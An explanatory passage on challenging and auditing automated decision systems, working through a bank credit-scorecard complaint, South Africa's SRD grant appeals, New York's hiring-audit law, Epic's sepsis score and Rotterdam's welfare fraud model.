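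Six months is short for a disputed decision. Mara took four months to write her letter, and CK's dispute over her Austrian phone contract lasted more than five years. The logs required by the act are also mainly for spotting risks and monitoring the system, so an organisation could probably comply without recording what a loan officer saw or why she refused.

American bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The documents they withdrew include the 2011 guidance on which banks had based their procedures and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a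 bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against breaches of law and unsafe practices. It describes keeping a list of all models as common practice and adequate documentation as helpful, but does not prescribe what either should contain.

Mara's scorecard seems to fall within this guidance because the developers derived its points statistically, even though anyone can add them up. The language model that grades her letter falls outside it because the guidance excludes generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note, described the regulators' request for information on such systems as still planned.

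The guidance would be a poor template for decision records in any case, because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and wrongly refusing Mara costs the bank only a little interest. Regulation B is more relevant. It generally requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision.

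### Following Mara's challenge

Mara can start a challenge only if the refusal letter gives a reason she can recognise. "Missed payment on 3 March 2025, reported by the credit agency" lets her check her own statements, while "payment history" would not have helped her much. The letter should also include a contact. She asks for her data, and under the GDPR the bank normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

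The complaints manager asks the credit agency where the entry came from. It turns out that the agency had mixed up her file with that of another M. Lind who shares her birthday. The agency has to correct its own file as well, or the next lender will see the same missed payment. The bank then rescores her, and the result depends on which data and which scorecard it uses:

| Data | Scorecard | Payment history | Score | Result |
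|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, corrected | Version 1 | 200 | 580 | Pass |
| January, corrected | Version 2, after the refit | 180 | 560 | Refusal |
| May, uncorrected | Version 1 | 200 | 580 | Pass |

The bank has to use version 1 and the corrected January data to find out how the mistake affected Mara's January result. Version 2 no longer lowers the score for a single missed payment, so a bank using it could truthfully tell her that the correction makes no difference today, and she would never learn that she should have passed in January. Using the uncorrected data from May would give her the right score by luck, but the bank would have no reason to look for other mixed-up files.

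Other applicants who scored 580 in January passed, and Mara missed out only because of somebody else's payment. It seems fairer to treat her as the bank treated them, even if it now trusts version 2 more and version 2 would refuse her. The exception is if her circumstances have changed. If she has since lost her job, for example, a €10,000 loan would be a poor way to make amends.

Someone other than the original officer should then review the case, with the authority to reverse the refusal and enough time to read what the officer left unopened. In its reply, the bank should tell Mara that the entry was wrong, what the rescoring showed, what it has decided and where she can complain if she still disagrees.

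The bank also has to look for other people affected by the same error. The agency had matched files by surname, initial and date of birth, so the bank searches its records for every entry matched that way. Suppose it finds 340 people, 41 of whom had someone else's data on file, and nine of those 41 were refused but would have passed without that data. The bank should reopen the nine refusals and tell the other 32 what it corrected. The search should also find people who benefited from the error and so are unlikely to complain, such as the other M. Lind, whose score was too high because his missed payment was recorded on Mara's file.

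### Appeals against a South African grant decision

All these steps could achieve nothing if the bank's review only repeats the original check. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had an appeal process much like that. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults with little or no income. The system uses an income cut-off of R624 a month rather than ranking applicants by score.

Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes the application and appeal process. From April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, checked applicants against government databases and looked at deposits in their bank accounts. If the two checks conflicted, the bank check prevailed. Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal to a tribunal, again only online, and could not submit evidence they had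 left out of their application.

Suppose a man's sister sent him R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever it was for, so the R700 would put him over the limit. He could not show the tribunal the pharmacy bill, and it would apply the same cut-off to the same R700.

In January 2025, Twala found that the online-only rule, the ban on new evidence and both automated checks were unconstitutional. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. It defended the checks as protection against fraud, but Twala concluded that the government was using them to save money by keeping eligible people out.

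The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is uncertain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, and the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop to the new digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which a later settlement raised to R624, so some of the people who lost the grant were over the new limit.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, counsel for the groups that brought the case, told the judges that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. He also cited sources that put wrongful exclusions as high as 33%. The 99% failure rate doesn't by itself prove that the refusals are wrong, since many people over the limit may appeal anyway.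 The 33% is an upper figure from one side's lawyer. A similar estimate of 35%, which Twala's judgment quotes, dates from 2021, before the bank check took precedence.

SASSA could estimate what share of refused appeals were wrongly refused by having staff examine the applicants' evidence in a random sample of 1,000. At half an hour each, the review would take 500 hours, and the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

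GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, for the government, argued that the online system was the only practical way to handle about 15 million people, and that relying on human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He has a point about scale, since SASSA would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers if staff spent ten minutes on each of a million appeals a month. But it could reserve human review for appeals that include new evidence about a particular entry or deposit, and let software sort the rest.

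Van Eeden also said that refused applicants learn the reasons and can get the relevant database corrected. A correction may help someone whom an old record lists as employed, although Twala thought it absurd to make poor people maintain the government's databases. It would not help the man with the medicine money, because the deposit is real. He needs someone to accept that the money was not income.

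*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the judges had still not ruled and that the government was holding back a wider income support policy until they did. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, had argued that people refused such support by a machine are owed individual, intelligible reasons. Those reasons would help only if applicants could also answer them. Under the old rules, a man who learned that SASSA had refused him over a R700 deposit would know what went wrong but could not prove it.

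### When explanations discourage appeals

Explanations can also make people less inclined to appeal. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research with Trinity College Dublin, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court ruling made with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

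On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages were above the midpoint of 4, so people still leaned towards appealing on average.

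Perhaps the explanations helped people see that they had no grounds for an appeal. One interviewee in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) expected explanations to have this effect, and another said people needed an explanation to appeal at all. But an explanation might also pacify people without helping them judge the ruling. A third interviewee was willing to accept any result as long as someone explained how they had reached it.

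The Dublin figures fit pacification somewhat better. Learning how the AI works in general lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as learning how it had reached its recommendation, even though general information gives a litigant little basis for deciding whether her own ruling was right. The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, but that estimate is less secure than the drop in intention to appeal, because researchers can't assign a feeling of respect at random. Courts should treat people with respect anyway, but doing so doesn't make their rulings correct.

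If explanations help people understand rulings, appeals should fall only when the ruling is correct, whereas if they merely pacify people, appeals should fall for mistaken rulings too. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to vary whether the ruling is correct, and the press release reports no such comparison. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. An explanation that cuts all appeals by a fifth would prevent 90 appeals against correct rulings, but it would also leave 10 more people with a wrong ruling that nobody re-examines.

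Losing a real case may also feel very different from imagining it. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

The bank can run the missing comparison on its own letters. It could give each volunteer an invented applicant's documents and a refusal letter, with half of the refusals based on an entry that the documents contradict. A good letter should increase challenges to the mistaken refusals but not to the sound ones.

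The bank should count both the complaints it receives from real applicants and the corrections that result. If 200 people complain in a year and 40 are right, the bank corrects 40 decisions. If it then rewrites its letters and only 100 people complain, of whom 20 are right, complaints have halved, but the bank has probably missed about 20 mistakes that it would previously have found.

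## Auditing a scoring system

Mara's complaint led the bank to discover nine wrong refusals, but complaints are unlikely to expose a scorecard that rates every newcomer a little too low. Somebody who neither built the system nor profits from it has to audit all of it to find faults like that.

### The steps in order

The auditor first checks the target, because a model can predict the wrong thing very accurately. Mara's bank predicts which borrowers will fall three months behind on payments, so the auditor samples 200 borrowers marked as bad in its files and finds out what happened to them. If 60 of them later caught up and repaid in full, the bank has been refusing some applicants because they resemble customers who cost it little.

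Next he traces a sample of the data to the original documents and looks for people missing from the training data. Everyone the bank refused is missing, for example.

He can then check calibration by counting defaults. If 400 borrowers had scores that implied a 7.4% risk, about 30 should have defaulted, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 20 or more than 40. He repeats the count for newcomers alone, since a score can be right on average and still overstate the risk for one group.

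To compare errors by group, he works out how often people in each group who repaid had scored below the cut-off. This requires data on borrowers who got a loan despite a low score, such as those whom officers approved on other evidence. These borrowers aren't typical, so the result will be rough. He should also check several characteristics, because correcting a gap in one can open a gap in another, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check.

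He repeats these counts for each quarter to see whether the score is stable. In a recession, defaults might double in every band while the ranking of applicants stays the same. He then tests whether the explanations are faithful. Finally, he uses the decision records to see what officers did with the scores and how their overrides turned out.

| Step | Least access the auditor needs | What wider access adds |
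|---|---|---|
| Target | Design documents and a sample of customer files | Papers on targets the bank rejected |
| Data | Training data and their sources | Code that cleaned the data |
| Calibration | Past scores and outcomes | Training data, to find the cause of an error |
| Errors by group | Past scores, outcomes and group membership | Queries that change one characteristic at a time |
| Stability | Past scores and outcomes from several periods | Queries that reveal changes to the model |
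| Explanations | Queries, and the explanations people received | Model and data, to retrain and compare |
| Reviewers' use | Decision records | Interviews, and files with planted errors |

### How much access is enough

With query access, an auditor can send in cases and see the scores, but not how the system produced them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess where the faults are. They can't study the model separately from any filters around it. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those and leave the underlying fault in place. And when a test fails, the auditor can't see what caused the failure.

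"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should see inside the model and also have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

Most of their examples are neural networks, and the argument is weaker for small models. Mara's first scorecard allows only 108 combinations of bands. An auditor who knew that it added up points could work out every difference in points between bands from ten well-chosen queries. For a simple score like this, the data and documents matter more than the formula, because the queries would not show him anything about the target or how the credit agency matches payments to people.

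*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for any audit because it works on every kind of model, shows how the system being audited behaves, and carries less risk than wider access. This is compatible with Casper's position, since the minimum may not be enough for a thorough audit.

Suppliers object that wider access could leak the model or their trade secrets. When Google lobbied the EU over its AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then having the developer run those tests on the real model and data. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements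 and rules on conflicts of interest already bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors try to hire them.

They concede that an interface both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and secure enough for the developer still needs research. A bank with a scorecard can avoid the wait by giving the auditor a desk and a computer that stays in the building. This also addresses most of the privacy objection, which is more serious here than the trade-secret objection because the training files describe other customers.

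### What the impact ratio leaves out

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from nothing more than a count of who passed. Suppose an employer's software selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 150 in another:

selection rates: 60 ÷ 200 = 30% and 30 ÷ 150 = 20%

impact ratio = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

American agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The rule also ignores chance. With so few applicants, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.98.

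The ratio doesn't measure accuracy. An employer that picked staff by drawing lots would get a ratio of about 1 but hire many unsuitable people.

The impact ratio also doesn't show why the selection rates differ. Suppose the job requires a licence and the software selects only licensed applicants. If 100 people in the first group and 50 in the second hold the licence, the software selects 60% of the licensed applicants in each group. If 75 people in the second group hold it and the software selects the same number of people from each group as before, it selects 60% of the licensed applicants in the first group but only 40% in the second. The impact ratio is 0.67 in both cases, but only in the second case does the software seem to treat equally qualified people differently. Even in the first case, someone should ask whether the job really needs the licence.

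### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City law has allowed employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool.

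The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a scoring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It may also have withheld a bad result, since a discrimination case could cost far more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

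Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 published audits from 44 reports and found that 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had reported, from a much smaller set of reports, that nearly all audits showed ratios above 0.8. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit contains many ratios and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it among the 53%.

In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose race or sex the auditor didn't know. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose 20 more applicants had not stated their group. If all of them belonged to the second group, its selection rate would lie between 30 ÷ 170 and 50 ÷ 170, depending on how many of them were selected, and the impact ratio between 0.59 and 0.98.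 By this method, 70% of the published ratios for which the figures were available could be below 0.8. The researchers say this assumption is extreme. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits did not measure a tool's effect on real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used such data. In at least one case, the tool's scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores will usually produce ratios near 1, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

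For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law's ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore publish a perfect ratio even if nearly all its interviews went to one group.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and published the results that December. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The comparison does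 not cover employers that published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but they have good reason to criticise the department's reliance on complaints, because a rejected applicant can hardly complain about a tool she doesn't know the employer used.

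### The Epic sepsis score

A hospital can learn a lot about a scoring system by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, even without seeing how it calculates them. Epic, a supplier of medical-records software, sells a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of the score after its release in 2018.

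Epic's own studies at three sites put the area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. External validations, the best known from 2021, generally found lower values. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering about 920,000 cases and found a value of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external figures from 0.47 to 0.83, so Epic may have reported its own sites correctly, even though its figures were a poor guide to other hospitals.

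The outputs alone didn't explain why. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists antibiotics among the likely causes, because the first version used them as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning based on that order may come too late to be useful. An auditor would need the list of inputs to notice this.

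Epic released a second version in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the first version ran silently in the background:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Area under the curve, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
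| Flagged patients who developed sepsis, when the score catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, and this time the external results broadly match the vendor's. But most flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected.

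A score's measured performance depends as much on how researchers count successes as on the model. The score updates every 15 minutes, and researchers count a patient as a success if the score crosses the cut-off at any time before sepsis begins. But a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. If only alerts within four hours of sepsis counted as successes, staff would have to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one.

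Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a score that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. There may be a good medical reason for the exclusion, but a hospital that reads only the headline figure would overestimate how many patients the score can help.

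Better predictions also don't show that patients did better. To find that out, the hospitals would have to compare what staff did and how patients fared with and without the alerts.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their predicted risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year, sometimes with home visits. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs.

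Journalists spent nearly two years getting hold of Rotterdam's model. Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city that handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, then accidentally included them in the code behind some charts. An investigation that depends on such luck can't replace a right of access. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public got a full picture of the system only six years after the city started using it.

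In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found that the inputs to Rotterdam's model included caseworkers' subjective comments, some of them on people's appearance, and several measures of how well people spoke Dutch. The code contained a script for testing whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. A list of scores would have let the journalists compare groups, if it had recorded who belonged to which, but it would not have revealed these inputs or the unused test.

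Because they had both the model and the data, the journalists could also separate the effect of one input from the effects of others correlated with it. For example, women might score higher than men because the women in the files were younger. To test the effect of sex alone, they made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores could then come only from the recorded sex. They report that being female, being young, being a parent and having poor Dutch all raised the score.

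According to the city's internal papers, the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If random checks found fraud in 10 of every 100 people, the model would presumably find it in 15. An AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a slight overstatement, but 15 cases are few for 100 investigations into people's private lives.

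Braun and colleagues still had no figures on how often investigators found fraud in each group, so the journalists could show that women scored higher but not whether the model was wrong about women more often. They also had only the training data, which did not represent all the city's welfare recipients.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) examine a list of inputs that a city official published in a letter in 2021. They argue that the categories themselves, such as language courses and past partners, would have revealed the bias before the city used the score, without anyone running the model. Reading the list takes little effort and should come early in any audit, but it only identifies inputs that might cause harm. Auditors have to run the model to learn whether a language course raises or lowers the score, and by how much.

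### Who picks the auditor, and what happens afterwards

Employers in New York City hire their own auditors, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved ones. The department excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, helped develop or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, even though it gives an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year a reason to be lenient.

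Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. That could be because the auditor is lenient, or because employers don't publish failures, and outsiders can't tell which.

The Epic studies had a better arrangement in this respect, since many of the researchers worked at hospitals that used the score and would suffer from its faults. Mara's bank could get closer to that arrangement by having its supervisory board, rather than the head of lending, appoint the auditor for a single three-year term at a fixed fee. Having a regulator assign the auditor and bill the bank would be safer still, but this requires a law and enough qualified auditors.

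The auditor's published report should state which version of the score he tested, what access he had, how many cases he left out and why, and the results at the cut-off the bank uses. Without knowing what access he had, readers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive of audits, because some New York employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

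Publication alone may change little. New York's law requires no action after a bad result, although discrimination law still applies. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis score in August 2025, years after outsiders had reported its weaknesses. The bank should therefore fix its responses before the audit begins, when nobody knows whom they will inconvenience:

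| Finding | Who acts | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the expected defaults in a score band | Chief risk officer | Stop showing officers the risk figure at once; recalibrate within a month |
| Impact ratio below 0.8 at the cut-off | Head of lending | Find the criterion behind the gap; replace it unless it predicts repayment well in both groups |
| Wrong main reason in more than 1% of sampled letters | Complaints manager | Send corrected letters and offer a new review |
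| Records too incomplete for a test | Credit data manager | Count the test as failed; repair the records and repeat it within three months |

The rule in the last row removes an incentive to keep poor records. If the bank counted a test it couldn't run as a pass, it could improve its audit results by recording less.
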